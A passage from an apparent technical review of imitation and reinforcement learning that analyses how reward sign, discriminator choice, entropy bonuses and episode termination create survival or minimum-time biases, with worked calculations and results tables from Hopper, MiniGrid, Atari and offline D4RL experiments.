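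The theory behind PWIL requires only that the reward decrease as c grows, so the reward need not be positive. Dadashi and colleagues chose an exponential, but −c would also qualify and would give a minimum-time bias instead.

The reward in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (CSIL) comes from a cloned policy. The method first trains a policy q by behavioural cloning, then compares it with a policy p that picks actions uniformly at random:

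r(s,a) = α ln( q(a|s) / p(a|s) )

Here α is a positive scale factor. The reward should be positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in demonstrated states, and zero in unfamiliar states, where the cloned policy q should choose actions at random. Suppose there are four actions, and q picks the demonstrated one with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. With α = 1, the reward is 1.36 for the demonstrated action and −3.22 for any other.

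The formula can give positive or negative rewards, but an agent that acts like the cloned policy earns a positive reward on average. In the example it earns 0.97 × 1.36 − 0.03 × 3.22 = 1.22 per step. In every state, this average is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The divergence is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the average is never negative.

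The derivation of the reward assumes that the learner incurs a penalty of α ln(π/p) for each action, where π is its policy, which would cancel this average. If π equals q, the penalty equals the reward, so every step nets zero and the agent has no reason to prolong or shorten the episode. To improve on the cloned policy, however, CSIL has to use a smaller penalty than the one in the derivation. In practice, it also penalizes departures from q instead of p, because policies diverged otherwise. An agent that follows q then incurs no penalty and keeps the full average of 1.22 per step.

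This matches the CSIL experiments on the robomimic manipulation tasks, where success ends the episode. CSIL at first performed poorly on these tasks because its rewards were typically positive, and the remedy was to shift them below zero. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* describes the same failure for inverse reinforcement learning in general, where the agent keeps collecting reward and never completes the task.

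### A loop that beats the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues show that the reward −ln(1−D) can make an agent delay reaching the goal. Their example has three states, s1, s2 and a goal g, and the episode ends at g. From s1 the agent can only move to s2, and from s2 it can return to s1 or go on to g. The demonstrator takes s1 → s2 → g. An agent that loops once takes s1 → s2 → s1 → s2 → g.

If a discriminator is trained on equal numbers of steps from the demonstrator and the agent, its best output D for a step is the step's share of the demonstrator's behaviour, divided by the sum of its shares of the demonstrator's and the agent's behaviour.

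| Step | Share of demonstrator's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | D | −ln(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 → s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| s2 → s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 → g | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

The discriminator has done its job here. It gives no reward for the step back, and it gives the most for the step to the goal, which the looping agent takes too rarely. Write r₁ for the reward of s1 → s2 and r₂ for the reward of s2 → g. The two returns are

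demonstrator: r₁ + γr₂

loop: r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The demonstrator's path is better only if γr₂ > γ²r₁ + γ³r₂, which rearranges to

r₁/r₂ < (1 − γ²)/γ

The left side is 0.693/1.099 = 0.63. The right side falls as γ rises and drops below 0.63 at γ ≈ 0.73. At γ = 0.7, the demonstrator's path is worth more than the loop (1.46 versus 1.41). At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth more (2.44 versus 1.78).

Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies both rewards by the same number, so their ratio and the threshold stay the same.

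An agent that gains from one loop would gain from another, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to s2. If the rewards stayed fixed, looping forever at γ = 0.99 would be worth about 34.8. The only drawback of going back is a two-step delay, which matters very little when γ is near 1.

### The same loop with an ideal discriminator

Jena and colleagues make a more general argument using an "oracle discriminator", which gives a reward R whenever the agent takes the demonstrator's action for the current state, and 0 otherwise. SQIL's labels do the same until the agent's own data includes demonstrator-like steps.

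Suppose the demonstrator reaches the goal in p steps. The agent copies the first p − 1 steps, but instead of finishing, it alternates for ever between a wrong action and a right one. The two paths earn the same until the last step. There the demonstrator collects R and stops, while the loop pays 0, then R, then 0, then R, and so on. Discounted to that moment, the loop is worth

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

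This is at least R when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is at least about 0.618. The length p cancels out. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

The thresholds of 0.73 and 0.618 differ because the discriminators differ. Kostrikov and colleagues assume a discriminator that has fully adapted to a particular looping agent, so it gives a higher reward for the neglected step to the goal. The one Jena and colleagues assume identifies the right action in every state and rewards all right actions equally. If r₁ equals r₂ in the three-state example, its threshold also becomes 0.618.

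Both calculations give exactly zero reward for wrong actions. In practice, the discriminator is a neural network whose outputs are rarely that extreme, and any positive reward for the step back makes the loop more attractive. Both calculations also assume that the agent can undo its mistake, which is possible when walking in a grid but not after dropping a glass.

Jena and colleagues also trained agents on five MiniGrid tasks with 1000 demonstration episodes of about ten steps each. With −log(1−D), agents succeeded in 3% of test episodes in an empty room and in none on the other four tasks, and episodes ran to the time limit. With log D and the same demonstrations, they succeeded in every episode in the empty room and in a task with a key and a locked door. They succeeded in 83% to 93% of episodes on the three tasks where an episode can also end in failure.

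### Why a two-signed reward starts out as a penalty

The reward h avoids the loop in Jena and colleagues' ideal case, because the penalty for a wrong action is as large as the reward for a right one. But the agent gets positive rewards only once it imitates well enough. Early in training, its behaviour looks nothing like the demonstrator's, and the discriminator quickly learns to tell them apart. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that most rewards are then negative, so agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating.

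Suppose a task has two kinds of step, A and B. The agent takes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the demonstrator does the reverse. The best discriminator outputs D = 0.1 for A and D = 0.9 for B, which gives rewards of −2.20 and +2.20. The agent's average reward per step is 0.9 × (−2.20) + 0.1 × 2.20 = −1.76. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return is −176 if it continues this way forever and about −9 if it falls over after five steps.

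This holds beyond the start of training. With a perfect discriminator, the agent's average reward per step under h is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The average is therefore zero or negative, even though h can be positive or negative on individual steps.

An agent with a negative average reward can still succeed if it finds and repeats the steps that give positive rewards. In the example, it could switch to kind B. This is harder in Hopper, because the agent has to stay up long enough to discover a steady hop. If it learns to fall within a few steps, it stops collecting experience from later in the hop, and the discriminator can still easily distinguish it from the expert.

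Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, describe the problem in simulated traffic. Their simulator removes a vehicle when it collides or leaves the road, so an agent can stop losing reward by crashing. They point out that a better discriminator strengthens the incentive to crash, because it identifies the agent's steps more confidently and gives them lower rewards. A comparison of two discriminators may therefore partly measure how strongly each one encourages crashing. To correct this, they add an offset that keeps the average reward at a chosen level.

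Wang's experiments suggest how complete the failure can be.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 1.007 | 1.069 | 1.101 | 1.101 | 0.913 |
| log D | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.014 | 1.104 | 0.887 |
| log D − log(1−D) | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.014 | 1.105 | 0.912 |

In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant (a four-legged walker), a fall or similar failure ends the episode. In these tasks, the two-signed reward and log D score the same to three decimals, which suggests that both kinds of agent learned the same behaviour, probably falling as soon as possible. In HalfCheetah and Reacher (an arm that reaches for a target), every episode has the same length, and all three rewards work. When an agent cannot end the episode, it can evidently learn from the discriminator with any of these formulas.

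These runs all used one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and Wang did not tune the settings separately for each reward. They show that a two-signed reward can fail in this way, but not how often it would fail after careful tuning.

### Does the bias vanish at convergence?

Under GAIL's theory, the bias should disappear once the agent imitates well. With a perfect discriminator, training on −ln(1−D) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's, and training on h minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both divergences are zero only when the two behaviours match, and an agent that matches the demonstrator also ends its episodes when the demonstrator does. Konstantinidis and colleagues likewise write that matching the real data is optimal whether the discriminator is weak or strong.

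However, Orsini and colleagues note that these results require all episodes to have the same length. The divergences compare the share of time each agent spends on each kind of step, but the return also depends on the number of steps. A Hopper that falls after 200 steps of perfect hopping has nearly the same shares as one that hops for 1000 steps, but its return is lower under a positive reward.

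The bias can remain even when the agent already matches the demonstrator. The discriminator can then do no better than D = 1/2, so the reward −ln(1−D) is about 0.69 at every step. Because this reward is constant and positive, the next round of reinforcement learning favours any change that makes the episode longer. Training therefore does not settle on the demonstrator's behaviour unless its episodes are already the longest available.

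In the three-state example, the discriminator counteracts delay by raising the reward for finishing. If the agent loops n times before finishing, it takes the step to the goal less often, and the reward for that step rises to ln(n + 2), which is the 1.099 in the table for n = 1. At γ = 0.9, finishing becomes the better choice once the agent makes 25 loops. At γ = 0.99, it would take almost 10¹⁵ loops, and the reward for finishing would then be about 34.5. Many implementations also cap the reward to keep training stable, and with a cap below 34.5, finishing would never become the better choice at γ = 0.99.

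The reward ln D favours ending episodes early. An agent that matches a demonstrator who hops forever gets −0.69 per step, a discounted return of −69 at γ = 0.99. Falling within five steps gives a higher return unless each of those steps gets about −14, which requires the discriminator to output less than one in a million on all of them.

The two-signed reward h is zero when the agent matches the demonstrator, so continuing is then worth the same as the absorbing state. A step that the discriminator recognises as the agent's gets a negative reward. At convergence, h therefore has no built-in preference for long or short episodes, while −ln(1−D) and ln D still have one wherever the agent can affect the length. The difficulty with h is reaching convergence, since its average is negative until then.

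## How much can a constant reward achieve by accident?

A discriminator that has learned nothing gives every step the same output, so the agent's reward is a constant. Anything the agent achieves comes from the sign of that constant and from the rule that ends the episode. Researchers have run this control on simulated robots, small mazes and Atari games. The results range from no success to scores well above the demonstrator's.

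### Hopper with an untrained discriminator

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 for every state and action. With the reward −ln(1−D), the agent received ln 2, about 0.69, at each step until it fell. Without any demonstrations, it still reached a score of around 1000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's and higher than behavioural cloning's. They averaged their evaluations over ten training runs with different random seeds and ten test episodes per run.

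The comparison with behavioral cloning makes the constant reward look better than it should, because the demonstrations kept only every twentieth step. Cloning does much better with complete demonstrations and would then probably beat a constant reward.

Hopper's scoring rule suggests what the agent learned. The bonus for staying upright adds up to 1000 over a full eight-second episode, so a robot that stands still throughout scores about 1000. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so every metre travelled adds another 125 points at any speed.

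An agent that hops at two metres per second and falls after 333 steps also scores about 1000. But a constant reward gives the agent a strong incentive not to fall and none to move forward, so it is more likely to stand or sway on the spot. The average could also come from a mix of better and worse runs.

Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that it is hard to credit the learned reward for an agent's performance, because reinforcement learning can often solve the task whenever the reward is strictly positive. Their Hopper result supports a weaker claim, since a constant reward took the agent only a third of the way to solving the task, and the agent probably did little hopping to get there.

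### A constant reward on top of a cloned policy

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* reports a similar control for CSIL, the method that derives its reward from a cloned policy. The control replaced this reward with +1 per step on Hopper and Walker2d and with −1 per step on the robomimic tasks, using ten seeds. The +1 reward was enough for Hopper but not for Walker2d. The −1 reward worked on simpler tasks such as Lift, where the arm picks up an object, but not on NutAssemblySquare, a harder insertion task. CSIL's own reward did about as well as the constant or better, and its results on the robomimic tasks varied less between seeds.

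These agents learned from the demonstrations as well as the constant reward. Their policy started as a clone of the demonstrator, and a penalty discouraged it from moving away from that clone. CSIL also draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations. The experiment therefore measures how much the learned reward adds to the rest of the method, and on Hopper and Lift it adds little.

With the penalty, the agent's effective reward at each step is

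c − β ln( π(a|s) / q(a|s) )

where c is the constant, q is the clone, π is the current policy, and β is 0.01 on Hopper and Walker2d and 0.1 on the robomimic tasks. Suppose the policy shifts one number in its action by k of the clone's standard deviations. The penalty for that shift averages βk²/2. On Hopper, shifting all three torques by two standard deviations costs 0.06 per step against a reward of 1, so the agent can easily afford to correct a fall. On a robot arm, the same shift costs 0.2 for each number, and shifting five numbers costs as much as the time penalty itself. The clone constrains the arm far more than it constrains Hopper.

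Even a weak penalty could explain why a positive constant achieves more here than in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment. A constant reward gives the same return to every policy that never falls, so standing still and hopping both return 100 at γ = 0.99. The penalty favours hopping because that is closer to what the clone does. Starting from the clone also helps, because it already hops and may need only small corrections to stop falling. However, the two experiments also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clone.

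In another test, CSIL kept its learned reward but started without a cloned policy, and it failed on every simulated robot task. This suggests that the cloned policy contributes much of the performance, although the failure could also have come from settings chosen for an agent that starts with a good policy.

### Mazes with one exit or several

Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 on five MiniGrid tasks, so the agent received a constant +0.69 or −0.69 per step, depending on which of the two one-signed formulas they used. They trained three agents for each combination of task and formula and tested each agent on 20 episodes. The table compares the negative constant with the learned reward ln D.

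| Task | What ends the episode early | Success with −0.69 per step | Success with ln D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal, behind a locked door | 25% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors; only the red one counts | 38% | 93% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door; counts only if the red one is already open | 0% | 83% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% |

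With +0.69 per step, no agent succeeded in any episode of any task.

Jena and colleagues say the agent completes the simpler tasks without demonstrations, but their results support this only for Empty. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal, it succeeded in 15 of 60 episodes. One of the three agents may have learned most of the task while the others learned nothing, or all three may have succeeded occasionally. The published standard deviation of 0.43 doesn't distinguish these cases, because any 60 results with 15 successes have that standard deviation.

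### Atari games

The largest accidental successes come from video games. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduce D-REX, which clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone, and learns a reward that ranks the less noisy runs higher. A final function maps this reward to between 0 and 1, so it is always positive. Since Atari players usually try to stay alive, the positive sign alone might have explained the results. To check, Brown and colleagues trained another agent the same way, but with a reward of +1 at every step.

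| Game | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1524 | 2216 | 5584 | 7220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 624 | 1122.5 |

The constant reward beat the demonstrator's average score on four games and its best run on three of them. It also beat GAIL, which learned from demonstrations, on all four. On Breakout, for example, GAIL scored 0.3.

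Brown and colleagues deliberately used weak demonstrators, which were partly trained agents. On Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and the constant-reward agent may have found it too. The scores also come from the best of three training runs, judged by the true score, which can make a poor reward look good. In *TAD* (2026), a robot model that received random noise as its reward briefly reached 42% success during training, while two variants with a discriminator scored about 26% in separate tests.

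### The ending has to mark what the designer wants

A constant-reward learner learns about the task only from the end of the episode. A positive constant can help only if an early end means failure, and a negative one only if it means success. Jena and colleagues tested this in the Empty maze, where changing only the sign cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Kostrikov and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with a learned reward, −ln(1−D), which is always positive. Even with 600 human demonstrations, it completely failed to teach a simulated arm to reach or push blocks quickly. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two versions of a three-state problem, one for each sign, so that a learner with a fixed bias does well on one and badly on the other.

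*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the end-of-episode signal as a leak of information about the true reward, so the agents in its experiments do not receive it. The paper gives the example of Breakout, where a reward of +1 per step is enough for a high score.

Designers can also make the signal more informative. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that ending a training episode whenever the player loses one made early training faster and more stable, and significantly improved performance in the more complex games. Those agents also received the game's points, so the result shows that the ending carries useful information, but not that agents could learn from it alone.

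In three of the mazes, the agent can end the episode without completing the task. In GoToDoor, an agent trying to end the episode quickly should open the nearest door, which will be red about a quarter of the time if the colours are random. Jena and colleagues give this explanation and a success rate of 25%, but their table lists 38%. They trained only three agents, so chance could explain the difference. In RedBlueDoors, opening the red door first only delays the end, so the fastest policy goes straight to the blue door and always fails. In DistShift, the constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal to the lava, except where the goal is quicker to reach.

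This explanation fits the success rates but is still an inference. A direct test would keep each maze the same but end the episode only when the agent reaches the correct outcome.

The constant reward probably fails in Pong for a related reason. A game ends when either player reaches 21 points, so its length is only weakly related to who won. An agent rewarded for long games should keep rallies long and the score close, and the +1 agent lost by about five points on average.

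### Surviving has to take most of the skill

Even if every early end is a failure, avoiding failure may be only a small part of the task. According to the task description in *PROF* (2025), the goal in Hopper is to hop forward, but none of the conditions that end an episode depends on forward progress, and a robot can avoid them all without moving.

The designers' bonus for staying upright shows how much of the score such a robot can collect. The expert scores below come from *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*.

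| Task | Bonus over 1000 steps | Expert's score | Bonus as a share of expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1000 | 2798 | 36% |
| Walker2d | 1000 | 4118 | 24% |
| Humanoid | 5000 | 9115 | 55% |

A Humanoid that stands still for the whole episode earns about 5000, more than half the expert's score. None of these experiments gave Humanoid a constant reward, so 5000 is an estimate of what a constant could achieve there. Standing is hard for this robot, and a random policy scores only 123, which is about 25 steps' worth of the bonus. With CSIL's learned reward, which is mostly positive, the robot learned to stabilise itself, but not in every run.

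Agents that learn from the true reward can also spend time in the standing stage. Brown and colleagues' partly trained Hopper demonstrator averaged 1029 points, and the recording they used for cloning lasted 1000 steps. If that recording scored near the average, the robot moved only about a quarter of a metre.

On Walker2d, the positive constant fell short even when training started from a cloned policy. The agent may have found ways to stay upright without walking. A clone that walks and then falls can lengthen its episodes by walking better or by stopping, and the constant rewards both equally. The penalty for deviating from the clone favours walking, but it is weak at β = 0.01. Alternatively, the agent may never have learned to stay up. Measuring episode length and distance travelled separately would distinguish these explanations.

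*Learning to Locomote* (2020) indirectly supports the first explanation. It trained a similar simulated walker on a reward for walking plus a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then scored the agents without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave the best results. With no bonus, the agent had too much trouble finding a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. A constant reward is the extreme case, where the agent receives only the bonus.

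The Atari results show the same contrast. In Breakout, a player who keeps hitting the ball also keeps breaking bricks, so surviving and scoring require nearly the same skill. Brown and colleagues explain that in Enduro and Seaquest, a player can prolong the episode indefinitely by doing nothing. The constant-reward agent scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest.

In Breakout, however, an agent can survive by waiting, because the player has to release a new ball after missing one. Brown and colleagues found that learned rewards with a small bonus for staying alive sometimes led agents to wait at a game's start screen. The +1 agent on Breakout clearly played, at least in the best of its three runs, but that run was chosen by its true score, which would have hidden any run that waited. So a constant reward can succeed even where there is an easier way to survive, provided the agent doesn't find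 it during training.

The problem is smaller with a negative constant. If only success ends the episode, the agent has to complete the whole task to end it, and finishing sooner gives a higher return.

### The agent has to reach the ending

A constant negative reward has a different weakness at the start of training. An arm that moves at random may never complete its task. Every episode then runs to the time limit and gives the same return, so the agent has no evidence that one action is better than another. Koenig showed that a penalty can still make Q-learning search systematically. But PPO, which Jena and colleagues used, makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, and no action does until the first success.

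Survival tasks don't have this problem. A random policy scores only 18 on Hopper, so the robot falls almost at once. Some falls come later than others, and the agent can start learning from the difference in its first episodes.

In DoorKey, only success ends the episode early, and success requires the whole skill, yet the constant reward reached only 25%. The learned reward reached 100% in the same maze with the same ending, so the constant reward lacked guidance on the way to the goal. This comparison suggests that the failing agents rarely or never reached the goal in training, which makes DoorKey the clearest case of agents failing to reach the ending.

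Starting the agent from a policy cloned from the demonstrations can supply the first successes. If the clone completes the task once in 100 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one success within 300 episodes. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 3%. This probably explains why a reward of −1 per step worked on Lift and not on NutAssemblySquare. The clone should complete Lift, the easier task, fairly often, so the constant reward only has to make those successes faster and more reliable. The demonstrations in the training batches also contain successful endings, but they may not cover the states that the agent reaches after a mistake.

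The effect of the number of demonstrations fits this explanation. On the robomimic tasks, CSIL's learned reward had its largest advantage over −1 when there were few demonstrations. A clone trained on few demonstrations succeeds less often, so there are fewer successes for the constant reward to reinforce. The quality of the learned reward also depends on the demonstrations, but even a rough one can favour some actions over others before the first success. On NutAssemblySquare with camera images, however, the clone could not solve the task even with many demonstrations, and neither could CSIL.

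## What does a learner do with no reward, or with the wrong one?

If every reward is zero, including the reward in the absorbing state, every policy has a return of zero, whether it falls over at once, stands still or hops forever. Maximising return therefore gives no basis for choosing between policies, and the learner's behaviour depends on the rest of the algorithm.

Even a network's starting values can break the tie for a while. If it starts with an estimate of 0.1 for every state, the target at γ = 0.99 is 0.099 for an ordinary step and 0 for a step that ends the episode, so the agent at first prefers to continue. If the estimates start at −0.1, it prefers to end the episode. The preference fades as training shrinks the estimates towards zero. Common algorithms can also include a bonus for acting randomly, a penalty for unfamiliar actions, or a reward for novelty, and these have a more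 lasting effect.

### A bonus for acting randomly

Maximum-entropy methods, such as the soft Q-learning in SQIL, reward the agent for keeping its choices random, partly so that it continues to try new actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a well-known example, adds αH to the reward at each step, where α is a weight and H is the *entropy* of the policy's distribution over actions, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, point out that the agent receives this bonus only until the episode ends, because the value target sets everything after termination to zero. The bonus therefore works like a hidden reward per step, and if the task reward is zero, it is the only reward.

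With a finite number of actions, H is never negative, so the bonus favours survival, but H can have either sign when actions are continuous. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, so a torque chosen uniformly between −1 and 1 has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69. If the programmer changes the units so that the same torque runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the entropy of the same behaviour becomes −1.61, and the survival bias turns into a minimum-time bias. Yu and colleagues mention the negative case but illustrate the positive one in their experiments.

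Their smallest experiment is a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end, receives a reward of −0.05 per step, and ends the episode by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. With α = 0.2, a uniformly random agent gets an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step, for a net reward of 0.09. It would need about 9200 steps on average to reach the exit, so it can keep collecting this reward for a long time. An agent that always moves right has to draw its actions from an interval of width 0.2, so its entropy is at most −1.61, which lowers its reward by at least another 0.32 per step.

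When Yu and colleagues kept α fixed, SAC made almost no progress. When SAC adjusted α during training to bring the entropy to a chosen target, as it normally does, it learned to finish every episode, but more slowly than two modified versions, SACLite and SACZero. SACLite leaves the entropy out of the value target and uses it only when updating the policy. SACZero subtracts the bonus's running average.

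They then removed the ending from the chain and changed nothing else. All three versions reached the right end and stayed there equally well. This is good evidence that the survival preference comes from the absorbing state. The algorithm supplies the bonus, but the bonus affects episode length only because it stops when the episode ends.

The effect also appeared in a simulated two-legged walker, which earns 300 points for covering the whole course and loses 100 if it falls. Under SAC, the robot learned to do the splits and stay there without moving forward. By then, most episodes lasted the full 1600 steps. The bonus had mostly decayed after about 1.2 million steps of training, but at 2 million the robot was still doing the splits. A temporary bias can therefore harm performance even after it fades, because the agent has to unlearn the behaviour it learned from the bonus.

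On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the three versions performed about equally. These tasks already reward staying upright, which probably masks the effect of a bonus that encourages the same behavior. SAC also did worse than SACLite on some robot-arm tasks with no terminal state, so the absorbing state cannot explain all the harm that an entropy bonus does.

An agent that maximises entropy may also avoid failure when failing does not end the episode. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that must never enter certain failure states. A safe policy chooses only among safe actions, so its entropy is at most the logarithm of their number, which is 1.39 for four safe actions and 1.10 beside a cliff that rules one of them out. The agent therefore prefers places that leave it more safe actions, both now and later. In a grid with a cliff, a higher α moved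 the agent's path further from the edge and lengthened its trip to the goal.

This mechanism needs a constraint or penalty against failure. Without one, the agent would treat the cliff as just another place to act randomly. Massiani and colleagues add that ending the episode on failure is a further penalty, because the agent can then collect no more entropy.

Some researchers treat entropy maximisation as a complete theory of behaviour. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), agents get no reward and maximise the variety of their future actions and states. They look for resources because they need them to keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says this inverts the usual view, since rewarding states become a means of staying alive. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and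 Active Inference*, extends the idea to agents that see only part of their situation. They switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about hidden states. Like SAC on the chain, such an agent seeks to survive because it can collect no more variety once it can no longer act.

### Wrong rewards in a fixed dataset

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, without further practice. An ordinary algorithm does badly here, because it may overestimate an action that the data rarely or never show, and it cannot try the action to find out. Many offline algorithms therefore use *pessimism*: they assign low values to whatever the data do not cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for one simple method, pessimistic value iteration, which amounts to

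Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − Γ(s,a)

Here E[V(s')] is the estimated average value of the next state, and Γ(s,a) is a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about state s and action a.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward, and trained about 16,000 agents in all. Of their five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The fifth, the Decision Transformer, predicts actions from a desired return and has no pessimism.

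Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. They cover Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and were recorded from random, medium and expert policies, a mixture of medium and expert, and the stored experience of an agent in training ("medium-replay"). Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table shows ATAC's results on seven of the datasets, averaged over ten seeds.

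| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
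| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, the agents trained on the three wrong rewards all did better than the agent trained on the true reward, and far better than cloning. They stayed up for almost the full 1000 steps, compared with 808 for the agent trained on the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

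We can also infer what the agents were doing from their scores. On D4RL's scale for Hopper, 0 is about −20 points and 100 is about 3234, so a score of 94.0 is roughly 3040 points. Over 1000 steps, that is about 3 per step, which requires hopping. With the reversed reward, the agents trained on random data averaged about 970 points over 959 steps, or about 1 per step, which is what Hopper earns for standing still. They also earned about 1 per step with zero or random rewards. All of these agents learned to survive, but those trained on random data probably did little more than stand.

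### Why leaving the data is worse than a bad reward

Li and colleagues explain the results as an interaction between the algorithm and the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the return from the rewards it was given, subject to keeping to states and actions found in the data. A cloned policy also picks actions from the data, but these can lead it to a state where the recordings stop. A pessimistic learner avoids such actions because its constraint covers the long term.

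Their settings for ATAC and PSPI show how strong the incentive can be. The target value had a floor of −2/(1 − γ), or twice the return from the worst possible reward if any reward was below −1. With zero rewards and γ = 0.99, the floor is −200. Staying within the data forever has a value of 0, while leaving after ten steps can have a value as low as −181. This is equivalent to a constant reward of c = 0 with an absorbing reward of a = −2. Since c − a is positive, the agent has a survival bias even though it never receives a positive reward.

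The same arithmetic explains why reversing the reward doesn't necessarily make Hopper fall. If the agent gets the worst reward, −3, at every step of a steady hop, hopping forever is worth −300. The floor is −600, so leaving the data after ten steps can be worth as little as −571.

This works only if a fall counts as leaving the data, so Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every fall from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept those steps, each fall would have led to an absorbing state within the data, with a value of zero. Under the reversed reward, falling after ten steps would then have had a value of about −29, far better than hopping forever. In these tasks, the survival preference comes from the data and the algorithm together, and the usual absorbing state would have worked against it.

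The deletion also complicates the comparison with the true reward, because the agents given that reward trained on data that included the falls. Li and colleagues also trained agents with the true reward on data without the falls, and report that the deletion made little difference to ATAC and PSPI. That holds for most datasets, but not for the random Hopper data, where ATAC's score with the true reward rose from 5.6 to 18.8 and its episodes lengthened from 79 steps to 567. So most of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from deleting the falls. On the medium data, the true reward without the falls scored 88.1, still slightly below the wrong rewards.

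Surviving is useful only if the policies that survive also do well on the real task. Li and colleagues call this a *positive bias* in the data. It can arise because an expert made the recordings, so staying within the data means copying the expert. It can also arise because bad attempts end early, so longer recordings are better ones. They call this a *length bias*, and it is strong in most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, where a fall cuts the recording short.

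### When success is the ending

In manipulation tasks, good attempts are short, so a preference for long recordings might seem harmful. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 110 attempts, 10 by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added.

Success was marked as a termination in this data, so it led to an absorbing state where the agent could stay forever. A successful recording was therefore, in effect, infinitely long, while a failed attempt timed out after 500 steps.

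Random rewards, by contrast, favor longer episodes because they are never negative. They average 0.5 per step, so a failed attempt collects about 158 over 500 steps at the discount factor of 0.998 used here, while a success collects nothing once the episode ends. But if the failed attempt then leaves the data and gets the floor value of −1000, its total is about −209, compared with at least zero for a success. Pessimism can therefore outweigh the survival bias, provided the algorithm propagates the low value back through hundreds of steps.

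ATAC did this on several tasks. When inserting a peg from the side, it succeeded in 83% of trials with random rewards and 92% with reversed ones, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for cloning. When opening a drawer, it succeeded in only 35% of trials with zero rewards, compared with 88% for cloning. ATAC did worse than cloning on that task even with the true reward, so the wrong reward explains only part of the gap.

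The original Meta-World tasks do not end on success, and all recordings from them would last 500 steps. Li and colleagues note that such data would generally have no positive bias. So the useful preference in these tasks depends on the absorbing state.

### Where wrong rewards fail

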